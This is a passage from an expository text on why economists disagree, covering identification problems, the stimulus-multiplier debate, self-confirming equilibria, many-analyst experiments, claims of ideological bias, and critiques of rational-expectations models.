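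The relationship between inflation and unemployment is a standard example. Suppose each typically differs from its average by one percentage point, and years with one extra point of unemployment have, on average, 0.2 points less inflation. Because the two vary by the same amount, years with one extra point of inflation also have, on average, 0.2 points less unemployment. An economist who thinks changes in unemployment cause changes in inflation will conclude that cutting inflation by one point requires five extra points of unemployment. Another, who thinks surprise inflation causes changes in unemployment, will conclude that it requires 0.2. Their answers differ by a factor of 25, and another century of the same data would only make the estimate of 0.2 more precise.

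*Towards a Political Economy of Macroeconomic Thinking* (Saint-Paul, 2011) cites a 1994 study by Robert King and Mark Watson showing that the same inflation and unemployment figures support either a Keynesian or a monetarist reading. It also cites Milton Friedman's 1966 point that data can identify a model only within a given family of models, and the number of possible families is infinite.

Data usually rule out some combinations of beliefs even when they can't show whether any one belief is true. In Saint-Paul's model, the government uses spending to offset falls in demand, and an economist can persuade people that the effect of spending is larger than it is. But the economist must then also claim that demand is more volatile than it is, since people would otherwise notice that the policy steadies the economy less than promised. Economists who disagree about one number therefore often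 disagree about several, and each set fits the same data.

Economists can sometimes resolve an identification problem by finding a different kind of data, such as experimental data, or by adding an assumption that rules out one of the models. But the new data may never come, and economists who favor that model can reject the assumption.

### The dispute over the 2009 stimulus

In February 2009 the US Congress passed the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act to fight the recession. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts the cost at $831 billion. The argument over the act was largely about the multiplier, the rise in output for each extra dollar of government spending.

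In January, Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein, who were about to join the Obama administration, had estimated that a permanent rise in government purchases of 1% of GDP would raise GDP by 1.6%. According to *Fiscal Stimulus Programs During the Great Recession*, they averaged results from "old Keynesian" models used by the Federal Reserve's staff and a private forecasting firm. The paper also simulated the policy in a "new Keynesian" model that John Taylor of Stanford had developed by 1993, and found a much smaller effect.

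The models differ mainly in what they assume about the private sector. People may spend less now if they expect higher taxes later to pay for government spending. Government borrowing may also push up interest rates and discourage private investment. The Cleveland Fed's *Why Do Economists Still Disagree over Government Spending Multipliers* (2014) describes the extreme case, in which households save a dollar for every dollar the government spends. That requires unrealistic conditions, such as households that expect to live long enough to pay all the future taxes. The effect of government spending also depends on how the Federal Reserve responds, what the government buys and how long the spending lasts.

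Economists could not settle the matter by watching the economy after 2009, because they could not observe the same economy without the act. Suppose the government spends an extra $100 billion in a year when output falls by $50 billion. An economist who thinks output would otherwise have fallen by $200 billion concludes that the multiplier is 1.5. One who thinks it would have fallen by $100 billion concludes that it is 0.5.

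The same difficulty arose over the narrower question of what the states did with the money they received. John Cogan and Taylor concluded that the states had used it to build up financial assets or borrow less, so the act had no impact on economic activity. In *Where Did All the Money Go*, Marglin and Spiegler re-examined the states' finances and objected that this conclusion is highly sensitive to assumptions about what the states would otherwise have done, some of which they thought clearly implausible. A state that received $100 million and borrowed as much as the year before may have saved the money or used it to avoid $100 million of budget cuts, and its accounts would look the same either way.

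Other economists compared states that received more money with states that received less. This provides 50 cases instead of one, but it measures a state multiplier rather than the national one. The comparison leaves out the effects of taxes and interest rates that affect every state alike, and some of the money spent in one state raises output in another. The Harvard economist Gabriel Chodorow-Reich quotes an earlier study's warning that the same state multiplier is consistent with a broad range of national multipliers under reasonable assumptions, and notes that many studies contain similar warnings.

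Economists use historical data to estimate how government spending affects output. Recessions lead governments to spend more, so simply comparing spending and output can't show which caused the other. Many researchers therefore study military build-ups, which rarely happen because of the state of the economy. But spending on soldiers and weapons may affect output differently from spending on roads and schools. Firms may also start hiring before the money arrives, so researchers have to estimate when people first expected the spending. The Cleveland Fed notes that the United States has only a few hundred quarters of data, with little variation in government spending since the Korean War. It concludes that any way of separating cause from effect involves subjective judgment.

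Estimates have converged somewhat. Valerie Ramey's *Can Government Purchases Stimulate the Economy?* (2011) put the multiplier for a temporary increase in government purchases, paid for by borrowing, between 0.8 and 1.5. She added that reasonable people could argue that the data do not reject 0.5 or 2.0. Her *Ten Years After the Financial Crisis* (2019) reported that most estimates of the average spending multiplier lay between 0.6 and 1. She accepted that multipliers might be different after a financial crisis, but was cautious about the evidence that the 2009 act had a larger one.

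The disagreement returned in 2020, when Congress passed a $2.2 trillion pandemic relief act. Some economists put the multiplier on government spending as high as 1.5 or 1.9, while others reused the lower end of the estimates from 2009. Both groups could accept Ramey's range for ordinary times, because they disagreed about how the multiplier differs in extraordinary times. The United States has had very few recessions like those of 2009 and 2020, so the evidence on that question grows slowly.

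### Wrong beliefs that policy never tests

Governments' beliefs influence what they do, which partly determines what data exist. Thomas Sargent discussed this problem in his January 2008 presidential address to the American Economic Association. He used the idea of a *self-confirming equilibrium*, which Saint-Paul traces to the game theorists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine. In such an equilibrium, people's beliefs correctly predict everything that happens while they act on those beliefs, but may be wrong about what would happen if they acted differently.

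Sargent's main example is a government that wants to keep both inflation and unemployment low. With simple numbers added, it works like this. In reality, unemployment averages 5% whatever inflation the government aims for, because people come to expect that inflation. Only surprises matter, and each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by a point. The government doesn't know this. It thinks that any inflation, expected or not, lowers unemployment:

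- the truth: unemployment = 5 − (inflation − expected inflation)
- the government's belief: unemployment = 10 − inflation

The government wants to minimize the sum of the squared unemployment and inflation rates, so it chooses 5% inflation, which makes (10 − inflation)² + inflation² as small as possible. People then expect 5% inflation, and unemployment averages 5%, as the government predicted. If inflation happens to be 6%, unemployment is 4%, as it also predicted. It thinks that ending inflation would raise unemployment to 10%, although unemployment would in fact stay at 5%.

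Two economists who each held one of these beliefs would make identical forecasts every year and disagree completely about policy. Even a thousand years of data under this government wouldn't settle their disagreement unless its policy changed. If the government had varied its inflation target at random, with nine times the variance of the surprises, it would have estimated that a point of inflation lowers unemployment by only 0.1 points. It would then have aimed for inflation of about 0.5%.

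Sargent thought something similar had happened with money. For centuries gold and silver coins kept prices fairly stable, so the record varied too little to show how the quantity of money affects prices. Economists worked it out after some governments tried unusual policies.

He also described a case in which data changed opinions quickly. He and Timothy Cogley simulated a policymaker who started in 1960 with three models of inflation and unemployment and updated their probabilities by Bayes' rule on US data. The policymaker initially gave a 98% probability to a model with a permanent trade-off, 1% to a model with only a temporary trade-off, and 1% to a model based on Lucas's work, in which no policy can exploit a trade-off. By the early 1970s the probability of Lucas's model was close to 100%. The other two regained some ground in the 1980s and 1990s.

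A strong prior can disappear in little more than a decade if the rival models predict different data. But the simulated policymaker kept choosing high inflation through the 1970s. Lucas's model predicted that following the other models' advice would do limited harm, while the others predicted that following Lucas's advice would be disastrous. Even a small probability of disaster outweighed the benefits of following his advice. Economists who nearly agree about which model is right could therefore still disagree about policy if some worry more than others about being wrong.

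Sargent said in the same address that macroeconomists' data can be "weakly informative" and that "this is why differences of opinion about how an economy works can persist".

### How long it takes to learn about slow changes

Even when data can in principle settle a question, doing so may take longer than anyone's career. *Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) measures how long this takes for forecasters who use Bayes' rule perfectly and have the right kind of model but don't know its parameter values.

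Their model splits the interest rate on three-month US government debt into two parts. One moves up or down by random amounts and has no normal level to return to, so its changes are permanent. The other drifts back to zero after each shock. Forecasters see only the total, so they have to learn how quickly the temporary part fades and how much of the variation is permanent.

Farmer and colleagues simulated 500 histories, each as long as the period from 1951 to 2019, with forecasters who at first underestimated how persistent changes in interest rates were. After almost 70 years of learning, the forecasters' average estimates of both measures of persistence were still far too low.

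Forecasters learn slowly for two reasons. First, if interest rates stay high for longer than expected, the temporary part may fade slowly or the permanent part may be large, and 275 quarters of data are barely enough to tell these explanations apart. When Farmer and colleagues removed the permanent part from the simulation, forecasters learned much faster but still needed decades. Second, a long record contains very few long swings. US interest rates went through only one great rise and fall from 1951 to 2019, so a forecaster with hundreds of figures has seen roughly one example of what she is trying to learn about.

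The low starting beliefs were reasonable given what people knew. Before 1951 the United States had nearly always been on a gold or silver standard in peacetime, and the yield on British government bonds had not gone above 6% since records began in 1727. With similar starting beliefs and real US data, the model produced errors similar to those of actual forecasters. From 1981 to 2019, the Survey of Professional Forecasters overestimated the interest rate a year ahead by an average of 0.7 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for the simulated forecasters.

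Forecasters trying to learn how much of a change in output is permanent also hardly changed their estimates between 1976 and 2019. Growth figures from those 43 years do little to settle whether a recession leaves a country permanently poorer, so two economists who started with different answers could still hold them.

Farmer and colleagues studied average forecasts and left disagreement between forecasters to future work, but their results are relevant to it. If one forecaster had started with the right numbers and another with numbers that were too low, the second would still be far from the truth after both had seen the same 70 years of data. Past accuracy would be a poor guide to whose starting beliefs were better. When Farmer and colleagues gave forecasters much vaguer starting beliefs about interest rates, the typical size of their errors barely changed.

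Farmer and colleagues expect learning to be quick for anything that fluctuates around a stable level or repeats a regular pattern, as the weather does over a year. But if the model's parameters occasionally change, which the researchers find quite plausible for interest rates, learning could continue for centuries.

### How much disagreement this explains

Weak data can prolong a disagreement between perfect reasoners but can't start one. Elena and Diego began with different priors and different views of how reliable the studies are. Farmer and colleagues' forecasters would have agreed throughout if they had started from the same beliefs. Anyone who thinks rationality requires a common prior will still find an error at the start of each dispute.

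If different priors are allowed, weak data explain much of the disagreement among macroeconomists. They disagree about the effect of a large stimulus in a deep recession, the long-run level of interest rates and the cost of ending inflation. For each of these questions, there are few relevant cases, rival models fit the record about equally well, or nobody has tried the policy. Weak data would also explain why the Clark Center's panel agreed more on questions with a large literature.

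Weak data explain less of the dispute about minimum wages. American states have raised their minimum wages many times, so economists have far more cases to study than they do for deep recessions. They disagree mostly about how to choose a fair comparison for each state, and the example of the possibly faulty study may fit this dispute better. Economists with different priors can reasonably trust different methods, and more studies that use the disputed methods won't make them agree.

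Weak data also can't justify much confidence. A perfect reasoner who knows that two models fit the record equally well will give each roughly the probability she gave it before. When Ramey wrote in 2011 that the data did not reject a multiplier of 0.5 or 2.0, an economist could reasonably have leaned towards either end. Certainty that the stimulus had done nothing, or that each dollar had raised output by $1.60, would have been much harder to defend.

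## Why economists who analyse the same data reach different results

Although Elena and Diego disagreed about what the studies meant, they agreed on what the studies had found. But a study's finding also depends on who analyses the data. Several groups of researchers have measured how much by giving many teams the same data and the same question. No other experiments have come as close to giving economists identical information.

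### One question, answered three times

Huntington-Klein, Pörtner and colleagues (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, had 146 research teams estimate the effect of one US policy three times, with less freedom each time. Most participants had PhDs, two-thirds were university faculty, and 40% had worked on labor or immigration. Everyone who finished received $2,000 and co-authorship whatever they found, so nobody needed a striking result.

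The policy was Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), which since 2012 has let some undocumented immigrants who came to the United States as children work legally. The teams had to estimate how much eligibility raised the chance that Mexican-born people of Mexican ethnicity worked full-time. They all used the American Community Survey, a large annual household survey. It doesn't record who is eligible for DACA, so they had to infer eligibility from answers about age, citizenship and year of arrival.

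In the first round, the teams could do this however they liked. In the second, the organizers required every team to use the same research design, comparing eligible people aged 26 to 30 in June 2012 with people aged 31 to 35 who would have qualified if they had been younger. If full-time work rose from 60% to 64% in the younger group and from 62% to 63% in the older one, for example, the estimated effect would be three percentage points. In the third, the teams used the same design on data the organizers had already cleaned, with each person assigned to one of the two groups.

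The table shows the middle half of the results in each round, leaving out the lowest and highest quarters. The width of that middle half is the *interquartile range*.

| Round | Median effect (points) | Middle half of effects | Interquartile range | Middle half of sample sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Few constraints | 2.6 | 1.2 to 4.3 | 3.1 | 61,600 to 356,787 |
| 2. Fixed design | 3.4 | 1.8 to 5.8 | 4.0 | 18,981 to 48,125 |
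| 3. Fixed design, cleaned data | 5.1 | 3.6 to 6.0 | 2.4 | 17,379 to 17,382 |

The figures for effects give more weight to more precise estimates. Without the weights, the interquartile ranges are 3.7, 4.3 and 2.7, and the pattern is the same.

Most teams agreed that the policy had raised full-time work by a few percentage points. But the first-round estimates ranged from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 66, and the third-round estimates from a fall of 81 to a rise of 65. Because of these outliers, the standard deviation was about 10 points in every round, and the drop in variance between rounds was not statistically significant. Cleaned data brought the typical teams' estimates closer together but did not remove the extreme ones. Even in the third round, when the teams had the same rows of data, 64% reported a statistically significant effect and the rest did not.

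### Why a fixed design did not bring the estimates together

The organizers had expected the spread to shrink with each round. It grew in the second, so they read the teams' code and found that most teams had not applied the definition of the eligible group exactly. By one count in the paper, 47 of 145 had applied it exactly, and by another, only 20% to 25% had.

Some departures from the rules were tiny. The rules required people to have arrived before their 16th birthday, but 14% of teams also included those who arrived at 16. Four teams seem to have included non-veterans where the rules required veterans, probably because the survey codes non-veterans as 1 and veterans as 2. Other departures were larger. For example, 16% of teams did not limit the group by birthplace at all.

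The second-round estimates formed two clusters, one around the typical first-round figure and a smaller one around the higher figure that most teams reached in the third round. Most of the higher cluster came from teams that had followed the definition exactly. So data preparation, which readers of a paper seldom see, affected the estimates as much as the research design did.

Even with the same rows of data, teams had to decide which characteristics, such as age, sex and state, to hold constant. The 435 submissions over the three rounds contained 333 different sets of these controls. The choice of controls hardly affected the results here, but the way teams used them mattered more. Teams that assumed each extra year of age had the same effect on full-time work reported an average effect of 5.8 points, while teams that let each age have its own effect reported 2.4. Outliers influence both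 averages, so the real difference may be smaller.

Differing priors do not explain this spread well. If researchers' beliefs about immigration policy had pushed their estimates up or down, teams with high estimates in one round should have had high estimates in the next. But the correlation between teams' first and second estimates was only 0.2, and between their first and third, 0.02. By contrast, the forecasters Patton and Timmermann studied stayed relatively optimistic or pessimistic for years. Huntington-Klein and colleagues also found no strong link between the estimates and the researchers' occupation, experience or demographics.

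The experiment covers only one question, and its results come from the teams' survey answers, which the organizers mostly did not check against the code. Part of the first-round spread is legitimate. A team that studied eligible people of all ages and a team that studied only those in their late twenties were estimating different effects, and both could be right. Such differences can't explain the spread in the third round.

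### The same spread in finance and sociology

For *Nonstandard Errors* (2024), Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues gave 164 teams 720 million trading records covering 17 years of a European stock-index future. The teams tested six hypotheses about trends, such as whether the market had become more or less efficient. Menkveld and colleagues call the interquartile range of the teams' estimates the *nonstandard error*, as a counterpart to the standard error, which measures only sampling uncertainty.

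The median estimate for market efficiency was a fall of 1.1% a year, and the nonstandard error was 6.7 points. The median standard error was 2.5 points, which alone would imply an interquartile range of 3.4, so the analysts' choices added more uncertainty than the sample did. Estimates varied less on questions that needed fewer decisions, such as the trend in clients' share of trading.

Some of those decisions look harmless but affect the results. Prices in an efficient market move unpredictably, so teams had to choose whether to look for patterns over seconds or over months. Over short intervals they tended to find that efficiency had fallen, while over long ones some found that it had risen. Averaging daily percentage changes can also show growth where there is no trend. A measure that alternates between 1 and 2 from day to day has no trend, but its daily changes are +100% and −50%, which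 average +25%. A team that turned such an average into an annual trend would report enormous growth. One team's estimate for market efficiency was +74,491% a year.

In "Nonstandard Errors", 164 research teams tested the same hypotheses on the same data. Each team received comments from two anonymous reviewers and later read the five best-rated papers. At the end, it could submit any estimate it believed, without code to support it. Over the whole process, the interquartile range of the estimates shrank by 47%. Perfectly rational teams with a common prior would have reached the same estimate if they had kept exchanging estimates, but these teams saw only a few of the other papers.

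Huntington-Klein and colleagues found no such benefit from peer review. Their participants reviewed each other's work in pairs, but revision was optional and most did not revise, so the two results are compatible.

Menkveld and colleagues also had the teams predict how far apart the estimates would be, with a reward for accuracy, and most guessed too low. Researchers who underestimate how much competent colleagues can differ are likely to blame a conflicting result on a colleague's mistake. One of the project's own findings also changed with the method of analysis. An earlier abstract of *Nonstandard Errors* reported that the spread was only weakly related to the quality of the work. After the coordinators switched to methods less sensitive to outliers, they concluded that the spread was a third smaller when reviewers' ratings were one standard deviation higher.

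Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, studied a more political question, whether immigration reduces public support for social programs such as pensions and unemployment benefits. Seventy-three teams, mostly of sociologists and political scientists, received the same international survey data. The 71 teams with numerical results estimated 1,253 statistical models, no two identical. About a quarter of the estimates were negative and statistically significant, 17% were positive and significant, and the rest were indistinguishable from zero. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, which brought the total to 89. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these conclusions, supported it in 23 and judged that the data could not test it in 12.

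Breznau and colleagues tried to predict the teams' estimates from 107 decisions, each taken by at least three teams, and from the teams' expertise and prior attitudes. These factors left 95.2% of the variance unexplained, including variance among the models that a single team ran. The variance between teams matters more here, and 82.4% of it remained unexplained.

Each team's estimate follows exactly from its code, so the unexplained variation isn't random. It is hard to explain because decisions work in combination. Suppose an estimate is positive when a team answers two yes-or-no questions the same way and negative when it answers them differently. Neither answer alone would help to predict the result, but together they determine it. With 107 decisions and 71 teams, nobody can test all the combinations. A later simulation of the possible choices, cited in Breznau's subsequent work, found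 that combinations account for much of the meaningful variation.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses. Immigration could mean the number of immigrants in a country or the number arriving each year, and support could be for any of six policies. Immigration might weaken support for unemployment benefits but not for pensions, so two conflicting estimates could both be correct. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had wanted to reproduce the common situation in which social scientists have a given hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. Both points are fair, because a vague question is one reason real researchers reach different results. Better analysts might not remove the problem, since AI systems that tested one hypothesis on one dataset also produced estimates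 ranging from negative to positive, according to *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026).

### Identical data are not identical evidence

If Elena and Diego download the same survey file, they have the same information. If they also shared a prior and reasoned perfectly, they would have to agree.

A perfect reasoner would use every record in the file, because Bayes' rule would give doubtful ones the little weight they deserved. She would assign a probability to every possible set of records given each possible size of the effect, allowing for the chance that someone misremembered the year they arrived. She would average over all the plausible ways of adjusting for age, weighted by their probabilities, instead of choosing one.

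Nobody can update their beliefs directly on hundreds of thousands of records. Economists drop some records, recode others, choose a method and reduce the data to an estimate and a standard error, then update on those two numbers. If one economist's choices give an estimate of 3 points and another's give 5, they will update on different evidence.

Elena and Diego had the same information, although a defender of perfect rationality might say that her 3 and his 5 count as different information. They calculated those numbers from the same observations, so the difference comes from their models or their reasoning. Diego has a different model if he has a considered view about how age affects work, but he made a mistake if he typed a 1 where he needed a 2.

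Other economists often can't tell which it was. Huntington-Klein and colleagues point out that the data and code that journals require often start from data the authors have already cleaned. A colleague who wanted to learn from Diego's estimate, as Farah learned from Georg's forecast, would need to know how Diego produced it.

Readers who take a published standard error at face value will also be too confident. In the first round of the DACA experiment, the median standard error was 0.7 points. The interquartile range of the unweighted estimates was 3.7 points, equivalent to a standard deviation of 2.7 in a normal distribution. The teams' estimates therefore varied almost four times as much as a typical standard error suggests. In the third round, the two figures were about equal, at 1.8 and 2.0.

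Chance differences in analysis explain why two studies of the same question conflict, but not why two economists take opposite sides for twenty years. If each economist's choices were as unrelated from one study to the next as they were in the DACA experiment, the errors would tend to cancel. After 20 studies each, the gap between two economists' average estimates would typically be less than a quarter of what it was after one. Something must push the same person in the same direction each time for a difference to last, and politics is an obvious candidate.

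### Whether views on immigration predict the estimates

Before the teams in Breznau's experiment saw the data, the organizers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) used the answers to sort the 71 teams into 31 that favored immigration, 9 that opposed it and 31 in between.

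The raw averages differed little. On the study's standardized scale, the average estimated effect of immigration on support for social programs was +0.014 for pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for moderates and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams. The gap was clearer in the share of estimates that were significantly negative, which was 11.9% for anti-immigration teams and 2.8% for pro-immigration teams.

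When Borjas and Breznau then controlled for the teams' size, expertise and academic disciplines, the gap between the two opposed groups grew to 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031. That gap would move a team from the 16th percentile of estimates to the 63rd. Five decisions accounted for about two-thirds of it, including whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants or by new arrivals, which countries to cover, and whether to use the 2016 survey. Other participants rated the teams' methods without seeing the results and gave the moderates the highest marks.

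The original study found no effect of researchers' attitudes on their results. Borjas and Breznau explain that it compared teams that had made similar analytical choices, and attitudes would influence the results through those choices. Similarly, a study of diet and heart disease that compared only people of the same weight and cholesterol level would miss most of the effect of diet.

Economists can reach different results from the same data without being dishonest. Borjas and Breznau suggest that researchers have limited time and stop looking once they find an appealing result. Suppose that every reasonable analysis of some dataset is equally likely to give a positive or a negative estimate. Two economists each try up to three analyses, one stopping at the first positive estimate and the other at the first negative one. Each has a 7 in 8 chance of finding the result she expected without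 reporting a false number.

The evidence that ideology affected the teams' results is weak, however. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the published numbers but argued that they depend on a coding error. The original analysis gave each disciplinary category its own baseline. A team that is alone in its category fits its baseline perfectly, so it provides no information about the effect of ideology. This effectively excluded four teams, whose 80 estimates went against the hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl put them back, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

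The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* argues that the link between attitudes and estimates appears only after controlling for discipline, and that Borjas and Breznau do not explain why discipline should have been hiding it. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 analyses, of which 81 showed no significant effect. The other three were Borjas and Breznau's preferred version and two close variants of it. One reader commented under the post that it isn't clear which result a supporter of immigration would want, since some libertarians favor immigration partly because they hope it will weaken support for welfare programs.

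Borjas and Breznau replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026) that the claim of a coding error was "simply false" and that nothing in the comment called for a correction. They checked 883 analyses and found an effect at the 10% significance level in 88% of them. The two pairs of researchers therefore used the same data but disagreed about whether bias makes researchers reach different results.

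The experiment had only nine anti-immigration teams and found only a small raw difference, so it is safest to conclude that it neither shows an effect of politics nor rules one out. Even on Borjas and Breznau's account, politics would explain only a small part of the spread, because the statistical models that include attitudes, expertise and discipline together account for about 7% of the variation in the estimates. Most of the participants were also not economists, and they had little to gain from any particular answer.

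### Politics in what economists write and whom they believe

In *Political Language in Economics* (2024), Zubin Jelveh, Bruce Kogut and Suresh Naidu found that economists' partisanship could be partly predicted from the phrases in their articles. Predicted partisanship was also related to the size of the effects that economists reported, in the direction that suited each side's policies.

Their data come from real careers, in which economists have reputations and policies at stake. But a correlation between economists' politics and their findings can't show which came first. An economist who keeps finding that taxes discourage work may become more conservative because of it, and that would be an ordinary response to evidence. Economists also choose what to study, so conservatives and liberals may work with different data.

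For *Who Said or What Said?* (2023), Mohsen Javdani and Ha-Joon Chang asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how much they agreed with statements by prominent economists. They randomly attributed each statement to a mainstream economist, a less mainstream one with a different ideology, or no one. Economists agreed less with the same statement when it was attributed to the less mainstream economist or to no one, although 82% said that one should judge a statement only by its content.

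A perfect reasoner could also consider the name attached to a statement. If Ana knows that one economist has usually been right about trade and another has usually been wrong, their names are evidence. Javdani and Chang argue that the economists in their study were not using names this way. Specialists, who should need such a clue less, responded to the names as much as other economists did. Changing the name did not affect how confident people were in their ratings, and its effect on the ratings themselves varied with people's politics.

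These are reasonable tests, but they don't settle the matter, because specialists may have firmer views than others about which colleagues to trust. The experiment also measured agreement with a quotation, which takes a few seconds and risks nothing, so it is better evidence of how economists react to each other's opinions than of how they analyze data. It suggests one reason why exchanging opinions doesn't produce agreement, since economists who give a statement less weight because of who made it will learn less from each other's arguments.

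### Economists who shape theories to influence policy

Economists who privately agree about the facts could also disagree about them in public. *Economic Science and Political Influence* (Saint-Paul, 2012) models an economist who knows how the economy works but wants the government to act on a different theory. The false theory must fit all the data, or the government would reject it.

In the model, the government can raise spending when demand falls. It wants to keep output steady but also dislikes changes in spending, and the economist may dislike them more or less than the government does. Saint-Paul shows that the economist's best claim about the multiplier is

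claimed multiplier = true multiplier × (government's dislike of spending changes ÷ economist's dislike of them)

Suppose the true multiplier is 1 and the economist dislikes changes in spending twice as much as the government, which minds them as much as it minds changes in output. He will claim that the multiplier is 0.5. Now demand falls by 3 points:

- With the true theory, the government would raise spending by 1.5 points, and output would end 1.5 points below normal.
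- With the economist's theory, the government thinks that demand has fallen by only 2.5 points and that each point of spending adds half a point of output. It raises spending by 1 point and expects output to end 2 points below normal.
- In reality, demand has fallen by 3 points and the extra spending has added 1, so output does end 2 points below normal.

The false theory predicted the result exactly, and the government did what the economist would have done in its place.

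Saint-Paul argues that when policy follows a mixture of two schools' theories, both schools exaggerate. He compares this to a game in which two players each name a number between 0 and 100 and care only about the average. If one wants an average of 45 and the other wants 55, the first will say 0 and the second 100. Economists with similar preferences could therefore take very different public positions. He thinks this happened in the argument about multipliers after the financial crisis, when prominent economists defended either 2 or 0.5 and few chose a number in between. Gordon and Dahl polled leading economists and could not find any who leaned consistently to one side, which is evidence against his explanation.

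New data can force the schools to tell the truth. If a war changes government spending for reasons unrelated to the economy, everyone can see what happens to output, and the false multiplier no longer fits. But the economist can keep his influence by making the theory more complicated. He can accept the war's evidence on unexpected spending and claim that planned spending has a different multiplier. That claim may well be correct, and the model gives no way to tell whether he is making it sincerely or strategically.

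Saint-Paul assumes that the government believes whatever the economist tells it, and that the economist knows the truth and cynically reports something else. He calls both assumptions stark. The first becomes hard to defend once two schools make opposite claims, because a government that heard both would suspect that someone was misleading it. As for the second, none of the experiments with many analysts caught a researcher knowingly reporting a wrong answer. In the DACA experiment, the researchers had no policy to influence, and their estimates still differed.

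## What the disagreement reveals about rational-expectations models

Each team in the DACA experiment made its own estimate of the same policy's effect. In a rational-expectations model, everyone a policy affects already knows the same figure for its effect. Evans and Honkapohja (2005), in *An Interview with Thomas J. Sargent*, asked Sargent whether differences between people's models matter in policy debates. He answered that a typical rational-expectations model can't describe such differences because it contains "a communism of models": "All agents inside the model, the econometrician, and God share the same model."

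People in rational-expectations models can have different information but not different models of the economy. Sargent, a founder of rational-expectations macroeconomics, said in an interview that some real policy disputes arise because the two sides have different models of how the economy works. So he accepted that the standard version leaves out a large part of what economists argue about, though he also thought that economists gain a great deal by leaving it out.

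### What economists gain from a shared model

A model in which beliefs drive decisions can predict almost anything if people may believe anything. Rational expectations removes this freedom because the economist works out people's beliefs from the rest of the model, so beliefs are, as Sargent put it, "among the outcomes of our theorizing".

This matters most when a government changes its policy. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, criticized the large forecasting models economists then used to test new policies. The models' equations described how households had spent and firms had invested in the past. But that behavior depended on what people expected under the old policy, so a new policy would change the equations too. Economists call this the *Lucas critique*.

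One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for investment, which lets a firm deduct part of a machine's price from its tax bill. Suppose a machine costs $100 and the credit is 10%. Lucas used an interest rate of 14% and assumed that machines lose 15% of their value each year. A firm buys the machine, uses it for a year and sells what is left. Leaving out the tax on profits, the year's use costs:

- $29 with no credit. The firm owes $114 after a year and sells the machine for $85.
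- $26.10 with a permanent credit. The firm pays $90 and owes $102.60, but the used machine brings only $76.50, because buyers can get a new one at a discount.
- $17.60 with a credit that everyone knows will end within the year. The firm owes $102.60 and sells the machine for $85.

The permanent credit saves the firm $2.90 and the temporary one $11.40. A credit that comes and goes affects the timing of investment even more, because firms have a reason to wait when it is off. If it is typically off for five years and then on for one, a year's use costs $30.70 when it is off and $17.60 when it is on. The $13.10 difference is about 4.5 times the $2.90 saving. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of tax credits on investment as if firms thought every change was permanent, so Lucas concluded that the true stimulus could be several times larger.

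In this example, a firm's investment depends on the chance that the credit will be available next year. The same chance describes the government's policy. Rational expectations requires this number to be the same in the investment and policy equations, which economists call a *cross-equation restriction*. If the government changes its rule, the economist changes the number in both equations and can predict investment under a policy that nobody has tried. Sargent has said that these restrictions are "everything" in Lucas's critique.

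The method works less well for a policy without precedent. Lucas admitted that it would be difficult, and perhaps impossible, to assess the actual credit of 1962 this way, because economists would have to infer what rule firms thought the government was following. According to QuantEcon's *1993 Prospects for Bounded Rationality in Macroeconomics*, Sargent later pointed out a deeper problem. Comparing the same economy under two policy rules is inconsistent with rational expectations, because firms that knew the true model would have given the change of rule some probability before it happened.

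Two economists could accept all the arithmetic about the machine and still disagree about whether Congress will let the credit expire. One would put the saving at $2.90 and the other at $11.40. In a standard rational-expectations model, every firm can take the first view or every firm can take the second, but firms can disagree as the two economists do only if they have seen different evidence.

### What people in the model know and economists don't

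In *Bounded Rationality in Macroeconomics* (1993), Sargent divided rational expectations into two requirements. Each person must do the best they can given their view of the world, and everyone's views must be consistent with each other. When an economist fits such a model to data, the people in it already know the probabilities that the economist is trying to estimate.

In a rational-expectations model of the 2009 stimulus, households know the multiplier and plan their spending accordingly. The economist who builds the model has to estimate the multiplier, and other economists will dispute the estimate. But economists belong to households too, so if the model were literally true, they would already know the multiplier.

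Critics describe this as a failure of *symmetry*, the principle that economists should describe themselves and the people they study in the same way. In *Sargent and the unbearable lightness of symmetry*, Esther-Mirjam Sent (1998) studied how Sargent tried to combine rational expectations with statistical methods in the 1980s. She concluded that he could not solve the problem of symmetry between analysts and actors or get around the no-trade theorems. The two problems are related because people who share a model have no reason to bet against each other or argue about the model.

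The households in these models also trust the models more than the economists who build them do. Sargent recalled that after about five years of statistical tests, Lucas and Edward Prescott each told him that the tests were rejecting too many good models. Many macroeconomists then turned to *calibration*, judging a model by some of its implications and ignoring others. That is sensible when a model is only partly right, but the households in it still act as if every probability it implies were exact.

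In an essay published the week after Sargent won the 2011 Nobel Prize, the economist John Kay attacked the shared model and compared it to central planning. He argued that markets are useful because they bring together knowledge that nobody has in full, and that the people who trade in them use many different models. Kay treated Sargent's remark about communism as a statement of faith, although Sargent had offered it as a limitation and gone on to describe self-confirming equilibria, in which people's models can differ. Kay's stronger complaint was that economists can reconcile almost any event with such a model afterwards, by adding "imperfections" or calling a financial crisis a random shock.

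The criticism from symmetry would apply even if economists agreed. If they all said that the multiplier is probably between 0.5 and 2, they would still know less than the households in their models. Their disagreement also shows that the available evidence doesn't lead careful people to the same model, so it is hard to argue that households could have found the true model by studying that evidence.

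### Defenses that don't require people to know the model

Milton Friedman gave the usual reply in a 1953 essay. An expert billiards player makes shots as if he knew the mathematics of angles and friction, though he may never have studied it. Likewise, a firm may set its prices as if it knew the economist's model. On this view, disputes between economists are irrelevant, just as physicists could argue about friction without affecting anyone's game.

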